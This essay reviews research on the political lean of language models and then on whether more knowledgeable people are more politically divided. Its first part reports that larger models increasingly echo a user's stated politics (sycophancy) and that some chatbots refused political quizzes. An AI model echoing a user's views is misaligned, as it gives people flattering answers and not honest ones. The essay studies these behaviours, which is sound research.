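Perez and colleagues (2022) had already examined size and politics in *Discovering Language Model Behaviors with Model-Written Evaluations*, a project led by the AI company Anthropic. They tested language models of seven sizes, from 810 million to 52 billion parameters, with varying amounts of RLHF. They used a language model to write hundreds of statements that a liberal or a conservative would endorse, had people check a sample, and measured how often each tested model agreed with the statements.

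More RLHF made the models agree more with both liberal and conservative statements, but the increase was larger for liberal ones, so the net shift was to the left. Model size alone seems to have had little effect on these stated views, although larger models changed earlier in training. The training rewarded helpfulness but left out the usual training against harmful answers, so the results may not carry over to finished chatbots.

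Growing agreement with both sides would be surprising if RLHF simply instilled an ideology. The models may instead have been learning to agree with whoever was asking, which researchers call sycophancy. Perez and colleagues tested for this by putting an invented user biography before each question. One biography might describe a liberal from Chicago who volunteers for progressive campaigns, and another a conservative Texan who hunts. Both were followed by the same question, which asked whether the model would prefer a smaller government with fewer services or a bigger one with more.

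The smallest models' answers hardly depended on the user's biography. Above roughly 10 billion parameters, the answers increasingly matched the user's politics. The amount of RLHF made little difference. In these models, then, size had a much clearer effect on whether they echoed the user than on any fixed lean.

A model's average lean can change independently of the gap between its answers to liberals and conservatives. Suppose a small model gives the left-wing answer 55% of the time to everyone, while a larger model gives it 90% of the time to liberals and 20% of the time to conservatives. With equal numbers of each, the larger model's average is still 55%, so the lean is the same, but the gap has grown from zero to 70 percentage points. That gap resembles polarization between two groups of people more than a lean does, although the division comes from the users.

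Echoing remains common in 2026 models. In *Framing the Narrative*, Macmillan-Scott, Jacobs and colleagues (2026) tested ten models on ten contentious topics in the United States, Britain and Australia. In every model with enough data, answers moved left when the user was described as liberal and right when the user was described as conservative. Stating the user's ideology had a much larger effect than stating their race, gender, age or education.

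The researchers also found that a question's wording can act as a political signal even without a biography. They wrote pairs of questions that differed only in loaded terms, such as "undocumented migrants" and "illegal immigrants". On a five-point scale, answers moved by an average of 0.74 points toward the side associated with the wording. Changing the terms reversed which side the model supported in 16.9% of pairs for open models and 4.2% for closed models. The closed models may well be larger, but they also differ in training, so we can't tell from this comparison whether greater size now protects against echoing. Wei and colleagues, whom Macmillan-Scott and colleagues cite, had earlier found that larger models echoed more on subjective questions, including political ones.

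Echoing may be more than one trait. Fu, Meng and colleagues (2026), in *How Identity and Opinion Shape Political Sycophancy in LLMs*, asked 13 models to comment on invented news events with evidence for both sides. Some prompts described the user's political type, some gave the user's opinion, and some did both. The models that shifted most in response to the opinion were not necessarily the ones that shifted most in response to the political type. When a prompt contained both, the shift was usually smaller than the sum of the two separate shifts.

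Fulay and colleagues' reward models scored single statements with no user present, so echoing a known user can't explain the trend they reported. Echoing could still distort questionnaire studies of chat models. If the questions use one side's preferred vocabulary and larger models respond to it more readily, those models will appear to lean further toward that side. Researchers could check for this by reversing the vocabulary, as Macmillan-Scott and colleagues did.

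### The strongest chatbots behave very differently

In 2026 the Washington Post put political questions to six chatbots and recorded whether each answer gave left-leaning arguments, right-leaning arguments or both. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 gave only left-leaning arguments in 80% of its answers, according to The Decoder's *Most major AI chatbots still lean left on political questions*. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro did so in 7% and presented both sides in the other 93%. The left-only share was 70% for DeepSeek V4 Pro, 43% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 40% for Grok 4.3. Arya, which the right-wing platform Gab advertises as built on conservative principles, gave only left-leaning arguments in half of its answers.

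Critics objected to how the Post asked its questions. It told the chatbots to write no more than 30 words at a ninth-grade reading level, which leaves little room for a second point of view. Some questions also paired a mainstream position with a fringe one. One asked whether the United States should use its military to conquer new territory, an idea that most Republicans would reject too, so arguing against it is poor evidence of a left-wing bias. The Decoder also objected that on some topics the right-leaning position conflicts with scientific consensus or human rights.

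These choices made a large difference when a critic reran the test on two of the models. With the Post's instructions, the results were close to the original. Without the word limit, the share of left-only answers fell to 62% for GPT-5.5 and 17% for Claude Opus 4.8. Without any instructions, the shares fell further, to 34% and 9%. The critic then dropped the fringe questions, keeping only those where at least 30% of Democrats backed the left-leaning answer and at least 30% of Republicans backed the right-leaning one. On these, GPT-5.5 gave left-only answers 16% of the time and Claude never did.

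But counting one-sided answers can also miss a lean, because a chatbot could describe both sides every time and then always recommend the left-wing policy. When other AI models rescored the answers to the contested questions for any preference at all, 73% of GPT-5.5's answers favoured the left at least slightly, compared with about 30% of Claude's. The fairer prompts removed most of the one-sidedness, but a substantial difference between the two companies' models remained.

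GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro were among the most capable public models at the time, so their results should have been similar if capability largely determined how far a chatbot leans. Their makers don't publish parameter counts, so outsiders can't check whether size explains any of the difference. Later training and the standing instructions that companies give their chatbots are more plausible causes.

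Other behaviour fits this explanation. In tests for Brookings' *Is the politicization of generative AI inevitable?*, Gemini and Claude Sonnet 4.5 repeatedly refused to answer political quizzes, while the guardrails on most other chatbots were easy to get around. In the Post's test, Grok gave only right-leaning arguments on transgender rights, despite leaning left on many other topics. Those arguments match the public position of Elon Musk, whose company makes Grok, and The Decoder took them as a sign of deliberate intervention. Models from one company can also differ. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 reportedly scored further left on the Political Compass than any other model tested, while the older GPT-4o was among the most moderate.

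Size could still have an effect earlier in training. A company could train a chatbot to present both sides without changing how its reward model scores political statements in isolation. Larger models also tend to follow instructions better, so a request for balance might reduce the visible lean most in the models whose underlying lean is strongest. Testing models of several sizes before and after their later training would help separate these effects.

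## Could the trend arise because small models do not understand the statements?

The trend could arise this way, at least in part. A small model that can't identify which side a political statement supports will look neutral, even if it would strongly favour one side once it could identify them. If larger models identify the sides more often, the measured lean will grow with size even if the underlying preference stays the same. Tests of chat models support this explanation for the smallest models, but it probably doesn't account for the whole trend. Nobody appears to have published the corresponding test for reward models.

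### How poor recognition hides a preference

Suppose a model would score left-leaning statements above right-leaning ones by an amount L if it always knew which was which. For each pair, it identifies the left-leaning statement correctly with probability q and otherwise mixes the two up. A correct identification adds L to the gap and a mix-up subtracts L, so the average gap is

$$qL - (1-q)L = (2q-1)L$$

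The measured lean is 0.1L at q = 0.55 and 0.9L at q = 0.95, a ninefold increase with no change in preference. A small model would have q = 0.55 without being systematically wrong if it recognized the sides in 10% of pairs and guessed on the rest.

Using the effect size d instead of raw scores would not solve this problem. If L is 0.5 and scores within each side have a standard deviation of 1, d rises from about 0.05 to about 0.45.

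If recognition were the whole explanation, the trend should level off, because going from 95% to perfect recognition adds only another 0.1L. Small models should also favour the right less than large ones do on topics where large models favour the right. A shift to the left on every topic would need a different cause.

### Neutral answers land in the centre

A similar problem affects the German voting-advice tests. Since a neutral answer counts as half a match, a model that always answers "Neutral" agrees 50% with every party that takes a side on every item. All five parties in the imagined parliament get the same number of seats, and the model's position is

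$$\theta = \frac{-1 - 0.5 + 0 + 0.5 + 1}{5} = 0$$

This is the exact centre, although the model has not supported a single centrist policy.

One real model, Mistral 7B, came close to this. It answered "Neutral" to all but three of the 38 English statements in the test by Exler and colleagues, and its agreement with the five parties ranged only from 53% to 58%. Their formula places it about 2% to the left, compared with about 25% for Llama 3 70B. But the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 scores about 13%, and neither Llama 3 model gave any neutral answers in English, so neutral answers can't explain the difference between those two. Poor understanding still could, because a model that answers "yes" and "no" at random will also agree with every party about half the time.

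A neutral answer does not prove that a model failed to understand the question. Llama 2 7B was almost always neutral in English but took sides on most statements in German. Its developers trained it mainly on English text, so one would expect poor understanding to produce more neutral answers in German. Rettenberger and colleagues suggested that safety guardrails might explain the neutral answers instead.

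### More consistent, but not plainly more extreme

The most thorough evidence comes from *Navigating the digital spectrum*, in which Debevc, Chatterjee and colleagues gave the Political Compass quiz to eight chat models. Four were Gemma 3 models with 1 to 27 billion parameters, and four were Qwen 3 models with 4 to 32 billion. The researchers tested each model at three levels of compression, storing its parameters with 16, 8 or 4 bits each. At each level they used 300 versions of the quiz across 14 languages. In the main test, they measured the probability the model gave to each of the four answers, from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree", rather than having it write a reply.

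A model can appear to hold a political position only because of the order of the answers. A model that always picks the first answer, "strongly disagree", scores about 0 on the economic axis but +4.36 on the social axis, which runs from −10 (libertarian) to +10 (authoritarian). Debevc and colleagues therefore reversed the answers, their labels or both in equal proportions, so that such habits would average out at the centre.

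An earlier paper, *Multilingual Political Views of Large Language Models*, listed the answers in one fixed order. In Turkish, it placed the 8-billion-parameter Aya Expanse firmly in the authoritarian-right quadrant and the 32-billion-parameter version closer to the centre. Some of that difference could come from the larger model having a weaker tendency to pick early answers. The paper did check that no model simply repeated one answer, although every model disagreed slightly more often than it agreed.

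In the tests by Debevc and colleagues, the smallest models scored near the centre, while the larger ones mostly scored on the libertarian left. Gemma 3 12B, for example, averaged −2.73 on the economic axis. But a model that scored near the centre may have given either moderate answers or strong answers that cancelled out.

To separate these possibilities, the researchers calculated directional agreement, the share of statements on which a model's most probable answer points in a chosen direction. For models without a persona, they chose the libertarian left in advance because earlier studies had found a lean that way. Each statement has four possible answers, two pointing each way, so a model that ignores the content scores 0.50. On the 43 social statements, however, a model that always gave the same answer could have scored 0.72, because agreement points the same way on 31 of them. The researchers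 removed this advantage by calculating the share separately for those 31 and the other 12, then averaging the two shares.

They also counted extreme answers, meaning "strongly agree" or "strongly disagree".

| Model | Directional agreement, economic | Directional agreement, social | Extreme answers, economic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3, 1 billion | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.79 |
| Gemma 3, 4 billion | 0.56 | 0.57 | 0.61 |
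| Gemma 3, 12 billion | 0.61 | 0.65 | 0.52 |
| Gemma 3, 27 billion | 0.71 | 0.70 | 0.61 |
| Qwen 3, 4 billion | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.58 |
| Qwen 3, 8 billion | 0.59 | 0.60 | 0.56 |
| Qwen 3, 14 billion | 0.65 | 0.64 | 0.74 |
| Qwen 3, 32 billion | 0.67 | 0.69 | 0.67 |

The smallest Gemma model gave extreme answers to 79% of the economic statements, so it was not moderate, even though only half of its answers pointed left. The largest Gemma model gave fewer extreme answers, and 71% of its answers pointed left. Directional agreement rose with each increase in model size in both families, while the share of extreme answers went up and down.

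Larger models were therefore more consistent without being clearly more extreme. Their average lean was still larger because more of their answers pointed left. The share of answers that point left and the share that are extreme can change by different amounts. When the researchers told Gemma 3 27B to answer as a centrist, its share of extreme economic answers fell from 61% to 21%, while the share pointing left fell only from 71% to 64%.

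### Separating recognition from preference

Directional agreement alone can't distinguish a model that doesn't understand the statements from one with mixed leanings. A model that understood all 18 economic statements but favored the left's position on ten and the right's on eight would also score 0.56.

A model that can tell which answers belong to which political side should be able to shift its answers either way on request. Debevc and colleagues told each model to answer as one of four political types: libertarian left, libertarian right, authoritarian left or authoritarian right. Gemma 3 1B stayed at 0.50 whichever type it was assigned, while Gemma 3 27B's economic answers leaned toward the assigned side between 77% and 89% of the time.

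These figures allow a rough correction, which the paper doesn't make. The average match across the four personas gives an estimate of q. Qwen 3 8B matched its persona on 62.5% of economic answers, so 2q − 1 is 0.25. Without a persona, 59% of its answers pointed left and 41% right, a net lean of 0.18 on a scale where 1 means every answer is on the left. Dividing 0.18 by 0.25 gives 0.72, the expected net lean if the model recognized every statement.

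| Model | Net economic lean | Average match with persona | Lean after correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3, 1 billion | 0.00 | 0.50 | undefined |
| Gemma 3, 4 billion | 0.12 | 0.55 | above 1 |
| Gemma 3, 12 billion | 0.22 | 0.79 | about 0.4 |
| Gemma 3, 27 billion | 0.42 | 0.84 | about 0.6 |
| Qwen 3, 4 billion | 0.10 | 0.56 | about 0.9 |
| Qwen 3, 8 billion | 0.18 | 0.63 | about 0.7 |
| Qwen 3, 14 billion | 0.30 | 0.68 | about 0.9 |
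| Qwen 3, 32 billion | 0.34 | 0.76 | about 0.6 |

In Qwen 3, the uncorrected lean more than triples from the smallest model to the largest, while the corrected lean doesn't rise. Better recognition could explain that whole trend, but it can't easily explain the step from Gemma 3 12B to 27B. Both Gemma models followed their personas well, yet the larger one leaned considerably further left even after the correction.

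I don't put much weight on the exact numbers, because the correction divides by almost zero when q is close to 0.5. This gave Gemma 3 4B an impossible value above 1. Following a persona also takes more than recognizing which answers fit it. Gemma 3 12B gave authoritarian answers to 76% of social statements as an authoritarian right-winger, but to only 47% as an authoritarian left-winger. It could evidently tell which answers were authoritarian, so something else kept it from giving them as often in the left-wing persona.

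### Other tests of understanding

A more direct test is to reverse a statement and see whether the answer reverses too. Ceron, Falk and colleagues (2024) did this in *Beyond Prompt Brittleness* with 239 statements from voting-advice questionnaires in seven European countries. They wrote a negated version and an opposite version of each statement, then measured reversals on a scale where 0 is chance and −1 is a perfect reversal. Six students who took a sample of the test scored −0.69 on negated statements. Mistral 7B and Llama 2 7B scored about −0.1, and on the full set neither beat random answers. Llama 2 70B scored −0.36.

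Ceron and colleagues concluded that a left lean "can be reliably claimed only for LLMs with at least 20B parameters". That threshold rests on two models, Llama 2 70B and GPT-3.5. Their answers sided with the left on environmental protection and the welfare state, but also favoured law and order and showed no clear position on migration. Better understanding of the statements can therefore reveal mixed views as well as a lean.

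Size had little effect in another study that controlled for contradictory answers. Faulborn, Sen and colleagues (2025), in *Only a Little to the Left*, rewrote each statement to express the opposite politics and scored agreement with both versions as zero bias. Base models scored near zero with wide margins of error, while instruction-tuned models leaned left. Among the tuned Llama and Falcon models, those with 13 or 40 billion parameters scored close to those with 7 billion. Perhaps models of these sizes understood the statements about equally well, or perhaps the trend is weaker than the voting-advice studies suggest.

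Political knowledge tends to grow with model size, but unevenly. The German benchmark *MÖVE* (2026) tests whether models can name the official positions of 64 parties. Accuracy generally rose with parameter count, yet the large DeepSeek R1 and the small GPT-4o Mini tied for first at 67.1%. The range of views a model can imitate also grows unevenly with size. In *Political Ideology Shifts in Large Language Models* (2025), researchers had models answer the Political Compass quiz as 200,000 personas. Qwen2.5-72B's answers covered 36.7% of the compass and its smaller counterpart's covered 14%, but those of Llama 3.1 8B, also a small model, covered about 35%. Parameter count is therefore a poor substitute for testing directly whether a model understands the statements.

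It is also unclear whether larger models are more consistent in general. *Utility Engineering* (2025) reports that models' preferences become more alike as the models grow, and that most current models have closely clustered political values. Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026), in *Incoherent Values?*, ran a harder test of the related claim that larger models have more coherent preferences. They wrote seven versions of each statement describing an outcome, from least to most desirable, and had models choose between each version and 30 fixed alternatives. If a model's preferences are coherent, a more desirable version should win at least as often as a less desirable one.

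Without reasoning, the smallest GPT-5.4 model passed this test in 25% of cases, the middle one in 54% and the largest in 41%. With reasoning, they passed in 58%, 74% and 59%. The middle model did best both times, and turning on reasoning raised the smallest model's pass rate more than switching to the largest model did. Some of a small model's inconsistency may therefore come from having to answer without reasoning. Few of these outcomes are political, so the result does not contradict the Political Compass tests, but it limits how far one can generalize from them.

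### A lean that needs understanding still affects training

One reply to all of this is that the cause makes no difference to the chatbot. Reinforcement learning uses the scores that the reward model actually gives. Under the usual penalty for moving away from the starting point, the ideal result of training can be calculated. If two answers start out equally likely and the left-leaning one scores higher by g, the trained chatbot should choose it with probability

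$$\sigma(g/\beta)$$

where β is the weight of the penalty. Take L = 0.5 and β = 0.5. A reward model with q = 0.55 has a gap of 0.05, and the chatbot picks the left-leaning answer about 52% of the time. With q = 0.95 the gap is 0.45, and the figure is 71%. The preference is identical in both reward models, but only the better-informed one noticeably changes the chatbot's politics.

This reply seems right to me, and it makes the recognition argument more worrying in one respect. A developer could test a small prototype for political lean, get a reassuring result, then train a larger reward model on the same data and find a substantial lean, even though the preference had been there all along. The cause still matters for forecasting, because a lean that depends on recognition has an upper limit.

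### What a check on reward models would need

Fulay and colleagues didn't test whether their reward models could tell left-leaning TwinViews statements from right-leaning ones at each size. The small Gemma model they used to check the statements got most of them right, and GPT-3.5 favoured the matching label for nearly every statement in a sample of 300 pairs. If a model with two billion parameters can identify the side of most statements, this ability probably explains more of any change between the 160-million and 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia models than between the 2.8-billion and 6.9-billion ones. That is only a guess, because Pythia is an older family without instruction training and may recognize less at the same size.

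A model can also lean without recognizing which side a statement takes, as the word-counting model trained on the machine-written facts did. The formula (2q − 1)L applies only to the part of a lean that depends on telling left-wing statements from right-wing ones, and the rest could come from style.

The missing control is a test of whether models of each size can recognize which statement leans left. Researchers could train a copy of each base model to score the left-leaning statement higher in TwinViews pairs, then measure its accuracy on held-out topics. Holding out whole topics matters because so many pairs are near-duplicates. The result would be an upper limit on q, since it would measure what a model can learn to recognize rather than what its ordinary scores depend on.

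Suppose three sizes of reward model had leans of 0.08, 0.14 and 0.18. If their values of q were 0.70, 0.85 and 0.95, dividing each lean by 2q − 1 would give 0.20 every time, and differences in recognition could explain the whole trend. If q were instead 0.93, 0.94 and 0.95, the same calculation would give a preference that roughly doubled with model size, from 0.09 to 0.20.

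## Are more knowledgeable people more divided along political lines?

More knowledgeable people are often more divided, but mainly on issues where political leaders have already taken opposite sides. On other issues, they may be no more divided than less knowledgeable people, or greater knowledge may be associated with a shift in the same direction on both sides. Nearly all of this evidence comes from surveys, which can show that knowledge and division are correlated but not that one causes the other.

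### Politicians' opinions fit together better than voters' do

One explanation for weak political patterns in people, as in small language models, is that many don't know which positions belong to which side. Converse compared how candidates for the US Congress in 1958 and a national sample of the public answered similar questions on four domestic and three foreign-policy issues. Converse then calculated how strongly each pair of positions went together, on a scale where 0 means no link and 1 means a perfect link.

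| Average link between | Candidates | Public |
|---|---|---|
| Two domestic issues | 0.53 | 0.23 |
| Two foreign issues | 0.37 | 0.23 |
| A domestic and a foreign issue | 0.25 | 0.11 |
| An issue and party preference | 0.39 | 0.11 |

The candidates' views on domestic policy predicted their views on foreign policy slightly better than the public's views on one domestic issue predicted their views on another. The gap was much larger for some pairs of issues. For example, the association between positions on employment and on federal housing was 0.59 for candidates and 0.08 for the public.

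Few voters could have used ideology as a guide. When interviewers asked a national sample what "liberal" and "conservative" meant, 17% gave a broad and accurate explanation, while 37% had only a vague idea or none. Many of the rest thought the difference was only about spending or saving public money.

But candidates differ from voters in more than knowledge. Parties choose them, and they have to defend a party program in public. And people who understand ideology aren't always loyal to a party. In the most politically sophisticated 2% of Converse's public sample, independents outnumbered strong partisans.

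### How knowledge could widen the gap

If people pick up packages of opinions from others, as Converse argued, anyone the information doesn't reach will have a looser mix of views. Zaller (1992), in *The Nature and Origins of Mass Opinion*, built a model of opinion change on a similar idea. People differ greatly in how much attention they pay to politics, and therefore in how many messages from politicians and the media reach them. A message changes someone's opinion only if they receive it, meaning that they come across it and understand it, and then accept it:

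$$P(\text{change}) = P(\text{receive}) \times P(\text{accept} \mid \text{received})$$

Knowledgeable people receive more political messages, and they are better at noticing when a message comes from the other side, which gives them a reason to reject it.

Suppose liberal leaders start campaigning for a new policy that nobody yet supports, and conservative leaders oppose it. People who know little about politics have a 0.2 chance of receiving the liberal message. Most who receive it can't tell which side it came from, so liberals accept it 55% of the time and conservatives 45%. Support reaches 0.2 × 0.55 = 11% among liberals and 0.2 × 0.45 = 9% among conservatives, a gap of 2 points.

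People who know a lot about politics have an 80% chance of receiving the message and usually recognize its source. Among those who receive it, 70% of liberals and 30% of conservatives accept it, so support is 56% among liberals and 24% among conservatives, a gap of 32 points. Higher reception alone would have widened the gap to only 8 points, and the other 24 come from recognizing the source.

If leaders of both parties campaign for the policy, nobody has a partisan reason to reject it, so everyone who receives the message accepts it 70% of the time.

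| Leaders | Knowledge | Liberals in favour | Conservatives in favour | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disagree | Low | 11% | 9% | 2 points |
| Disagree | High | 56% | 24% | 32 points |
| Agree | Low | 14% | 14% | 0 |
| Agree | High | 56% | 56% | 0 |

Zaller's model therefore predicts two patterns. Where leaders disagree, knowledgeable people are further apart than less knowledgeable people, which is polarization. Where leaders agree, knowledgeable people on both sides are closer to the leaders' position and no further from each other, which produces a lean, or shift in the average. Knowledge would raise average support in both cases, so a study that reported only the average could not distinguish them.

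### Evidence that people follow their leaders

Zaller used the Vietnam War as an example of one pattern turning into the other. American leaders mostly supported the war at first, and in 1964 the Senate voted 88 to 2 to authorize the use of force. Opinion later divided along ideological lines as more political leaders opposed the war.

A gradual split like this could also occur if well-informed liberals and conservatives each thought about the war and reached different conclusions. Zaller (2012), in *What Nature and Origins Leaves Out*, argues against that explanation by noting that between 1964 and 1966, the best-informed liberals turned against the war while moderately informed liberals became more supportive of it. The model can explain this if the louder pro-war message reached both groups but only the best informed heard the new antiwar one.

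A more recent survey of registered voters, from 2008, found the same pattern across eight issues, including taxes, abortion, Iraq and handguns. The gap between Democrats and Republicans was widest among people who scored highest on a 12-question test of political knowledge. Within the top quarter of scorers, 84% of those who wanted higher taxes on the rich also wanted few or no limits on abortion, compared with 27% of everyone else. The two issues have no obvious logical connection, which makes it more plausible that people learned the two positions together.

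Opinions on the budget deficit are even harder to explain by fixed values. In 2007, under George W. Bush, Democrats were more likely than Republicans to call the deficit very important, but by 2011, under Barack Obama, Republicans were more likely to say so. A growing deficit might worry people in both parties more, but it wouldn't explain this reversal. Both the party gap and its reversal were largest among well-informed people.

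Zaller describes a study by Achen and Bartels that followed the same people from 1982 to 1997. As the parties took clearer positions on abortion, the correlation between people's views on abortion and their party rose from 0.07 to 0.22, and from 0.04 to 0.36 among the best informed. But views on abortion were about as stable as party loyalty, and some people seem to have changed party instead of changing their minds. A gap between parties can therefore widen even if nobody changes their opinion on the issue.

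Zaller now thinks his 1992 book overstated how much leaders shape opinion, because politicians also choose positions they expect voters to like. People who adopt their party's position may not care much about it. Research by Lenz, which Zaller discusses, found that such opinions had little effect on how people voted.

### Climate change and other scientific questions

If people disagreed about climate change because they didn't understand the science, those who understood more of it should disagree less. Kahan, Peters and colleagues (2012), in *The polarizing impact of science literacy and numeracy*, tested this with a representative sample of 1,540 American adults. Participants rated the risk from climate change from 0 to 10, took a quiz on basic science and solved 14 mathematical word problems. One asked for the price of a ball if a bat and ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs $1.00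 more than the ball. (The answer is five cents.)

The researchers grouped people by worldview rather than party. "Hierarchical individualists" are comfortable with social rankings and wary of government interference, while "egalitarian communitarians" want less inequality and more collective responsibility. The average member of each group was an independent who leaned toward one of the parties.

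Over the whole sample, concern about climate change fell very slightly as science knowledge (r = −0.05) and numeracy (r = −0.09) rose. However, on a scale combining both tests, higher scores went with more concern among egalitarian communitarians (r = 0.08) and less among hierarchical individualists (r = −0.12). The gap between these groups also widened with knowledge on nuclear power.

All of these correlations are small, especially compared with the gap between the groups' average ratings of 7.4 and 3.15. If ratings within each group have a standard deviation of about 3, the gap would be roughly 3.7 points among people one standard deviation below average on the tests and 4.9 points among people one above, so the two groups were already far apart at low levels of knowledge.

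Kahan and colleagues suggested that people use their abilities to protect their standing among friends and coworkers. An oil worker in Oklahoma who worries aloud about climate change may lose friends, while one person's opinion has almost no effect on the climate. This explanation fits the data, but the survey didn't observe anyone reasoning about evidence, and the researchers called for experiments to test it.

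The pattern does not hold for every scientific controversy. *Individuals with greater science literacy and education have more polarized beliefs* (Drummond and Fischhoff, 2017) examines six topics using a nationally representative American survey. It measures knowledge by highest degree, science classes taken and a quiz on science facts.

| Topic | Identity that divides opinion | Wider division with more knowledge? |
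|---|---|---|
| Stem cell research | Political and religious | Yes |
| The big bang | Political and religious | Yes |
| Human evolution | Political and religious | Yes |
| Climate change | Political | Yes |
| Genetically modified foods | Little evidence of either | No |
| Nanotechnology | Little evidence of either | No |

Genetically modified foods are controversial, but they had not become part of the main conflicts between American political or religious groups. This supports Zaller's view that knowledgeable people divide when there is a group position to learn. It isn't an example of both sides moving together, however, because the gap would also not have widened if neither side had moved.

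Drummond and Fischhoff suggested two possible causes of the pattern. Educated people may be better at knowing which answer expresses their identity, or more confident that they can defend it. If people answer to show whose side they are on, surveys may show more division than exists in what people privately believe.

### Immigration in Italy and facts in the Netherlands

A later Italian study found that the political gap over immigration was wider among more knowledgeable people, but only because views varied with knowledge on one side. Savadori, Dickson and colleagues (2022), in *The polarizing impact of numeracy, economic literacy, and science literacy*, invited 2,008 randomly selected residents of Trento to take a survey, and 551 completed it. The researchers averaged each person's answers to 13 questions about immigration into a score from 1 to 5, with higher scores meaning more favourable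 views. They also gave a five-question numeracy test.

Their regression predicts the following scores for people who got none or all of the numeracy questions right:

| Worldview | None right | All five right |
|---|---|---|
| Egalitarian communitarian | 3.15 | 3.75 |
| Hierarchical individualist | 2.96 | 2.86 |
| Gap | 0.19 | 0.89 |

The gap is more than four times as wide at the top of the scale, but almost all of the widening comes from egalitarian communitarians. The line for hierarchical individualists is nearly flat, as it is for economic and scientific knowledge, yet the paper's abstract describes more knowledgeable hierarchical individualists as more concerned about immigration.

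It is also unclear whether skill with numbers is the ability that matters. Savadori and colleagues describe an earlier study in which numeracy seemed to widen the ideological gap in how risky people thought COVID-19 was, but the effect disappeared once the researchers accounted for verbal ability.

In *Understanding factual belief polarization*, Rekker and Harteveld (2022) used a survey of Dutch voters after the 2021 election to study factual beliefs rather than attitudes. On average, people who most opposed climate measures put the probability that climate change is mainly caused by humans at 37%, while those who most supported such measures put it at 91%. This gap was about 14 percentage points wider among highly educated people than among everyone else.

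The evidence for a similar effect of education was weak on income inequality. On the number of immigrants in the country, the effect was not significant and the estimate was in the opposite direction. Even on climate change, the extra division among educated people shrank by about two thirds and was no longer statistically significant once the analysis included political interest, hostility toward opponents, trust and social background. Political interest was still associated with a wider gap, so caring about politics may matter more than schooling.

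### Knowing more without agreeing more

People can become more accurate about facts without becoming less divided. Lee, Nyhan and colleagues (2021), in *More Accurate, But No Less Polarized*, compared 743 state and local officials in the United States with members of the public, including a main sample of 2,000 people. They asked factual questions on eight topics and scored the answers from 0 to 1 for accuracy. On average, officials were more accurate on every topic, by 0.09 to 0.16.

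Officials were about as divided by party as the public on one question and more divided on another. On whether the world has been warming, the regression estimate of the gap between Democrats and Republicans was 0.17 among the public and 0.16 among officials. The gap was similar because officials from both parties were about 0.1 more accurate than ordinary members of their own party. On how many illegal votes were cast in the 2016 election, the gap was about twice as large among officials (0.30) as among the public (0.14).

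On less partisan facts, the results were closer to Zaller's case of agreement among leaders. Officials of both parties were more accurate than members of the public from either party about the unemployment rate and the share of Americans born abroad. The parties barely differed on these questions, either among officials or among the public.

Division can even grow because people are learning. If mainly the side that likes a fact learns it from news coverage, average accuracy and the gap between the sides both rise. Lee and colleagues cite a 2012 study by Jerit and Barabas that found this pattern for issues with more media coverage. So a wider gap among knowledgeable people does not prove that knowledge has made them less accurate.

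### Why surveys can't identify the cause

None of these studies assigned knowledge at random, so partisanship could increase knowledge rather than the other way around. People with strong political commitments have more reason to follow the news, which could raise their scores on political knowledge tests. This explanation is less convincing for a quiz about electrons and antibiotics, but people who do well on such quizzes also tend to have more education, which can expose them to more political messages and to more people who know their party's position.

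In Zaller's model, a knowledge test is useful largely because it indicates how many messages a person has received, so teaching someone more physics or arithmetic might have no effect on their politics.

Careless answers could also make less knowledgeable people look more moderate than they are. Suppose two parties are really 30 points apart at every level of knowledge, but 40% of the least knowledgeable people in each party answer at random. The measured gap among the least knowledgeable people would be 0.6 × 30 = 18 points.

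Some mental skills may reduce division. In *Contested science*, Said, Fischer and Anders (2021) had 354 Americans read balanced sets of summaries about climate change and nanotechnology, say what each summary showed and rate their confidence in that reading. People whose confidence better matched their accuracy were less likely to become more extreme. This skill is different from knowing many facts, and surveys that measure only education or quiz scores can't separate the two.

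Biased reasoning, cues from party leaders, prior commitment and careless answers can all produce a political gap that is wider among more knowledgeable people. To isolate biased reasoning, researchers need to give people the same evidence and change only which political side it supports.

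## Do people who reason better use that skill to defend their side?

People who reason better probably don't, as a general rule, use that skill to defend their side. People misread data more often when it goes against their political side, and in a well-known experiment published in 2017, this bias was strongest among those who were best with numbers. But a larger repeat of the experiment found the bias at every level of skill, and neither it nor most other independent attempts have shown that the bias grows with skill. Researchers disagree about whether the bias comes from loyalty to a group or from what people already believed about the topic.

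### A table that misleads

Kahan, Peters and colleagues (2017), in *Motivated numeracy and enlightened self-government*, asked 1,111 American adults to interpret the results of an invented study. The results came in four versions of a table, all with the same four numbers. Two versions described a test of a skin cream for rashes, and two compared cities that had banned people from carrying concealed handguns with cities that had not. For each topic, the researchers swapped the column headings in one version, which reversed the study's result.

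One of the gun versions looked like this:

| | Crime decreased | Crime increased |
|---|---|---|
| Cities with a ban | 223 | 75 |
| Cities without a ban | 107 | 21 |

Most people take one of two shortcuts with a table like this. Some compare 223 with 75 and conclude that the ban cut crime, which ignores the cities without a ban. Others compare 223 with 107 and reach the same conclusion, which ignores the fact that more than twice as many cities had a ban as did not. The right method is to compare the share of cities in each row where crime fell:

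$$\frac{223}{223+75} \approx 75\% \qquad\qquad \frac{107}{107+21} \approx 84\%$$

Crime fell less often in the cities with a ban, so this version is evidence against the ban. With the headings swapped, crime fell in 25% of the cities with a ban and 16% of the others, which is evidence for it. The researchers chose the numbers so that both shortcuts would give the wrong answer in every version. 59% of participants answered incorrectly, more than the 50% expected from guessing.

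Participants also answered nine questions that measured their numeracy, and the researchers combined their party and their ideology into a single political score.

### Two predictions about skilled people

The experiment tested two explanations that the 2012 climate survey by Kahan's team had raised. One, which the team calls the science comprehension thesis, is that people disagree about facts because they don't understand the evidence. If that is right, numerate people should read the table correctly whichever side it helps, and the gap between the parties should shrink as numeracy rises.

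The rival explanation, identity-protective cognition, is that people unconsciously fit evidence to their group's views to protect their standing in the group. Numerate people have the same incentive as everyone else but are better able to act on it, so the gap should be widest among them.

On the skin cream problem, politics made no real difference. More numerate people did better, though only 48% of those in the top half for numeracy got it right, compared with 75% of those in the top tenth. On the gun problem, even the top tenth were right only 57% of the time.

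The gun results also split along party lines. When a table's right answer favoured one side, highly numerate people on that side were 45 percentage points more likely to find it than highly numerate people on the other side. Among less numerate people, the gap was 25 points. Both gaps are estimates from a statistical model for moderately partisan people who answered seven (highly numerate) or three (less numerate) of the nine numeracy questions correctly.

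The next table breaks down the extra 20 points. It shows how many percentage points more often highly numerate people found the right answer than less numerate people with the same politics.

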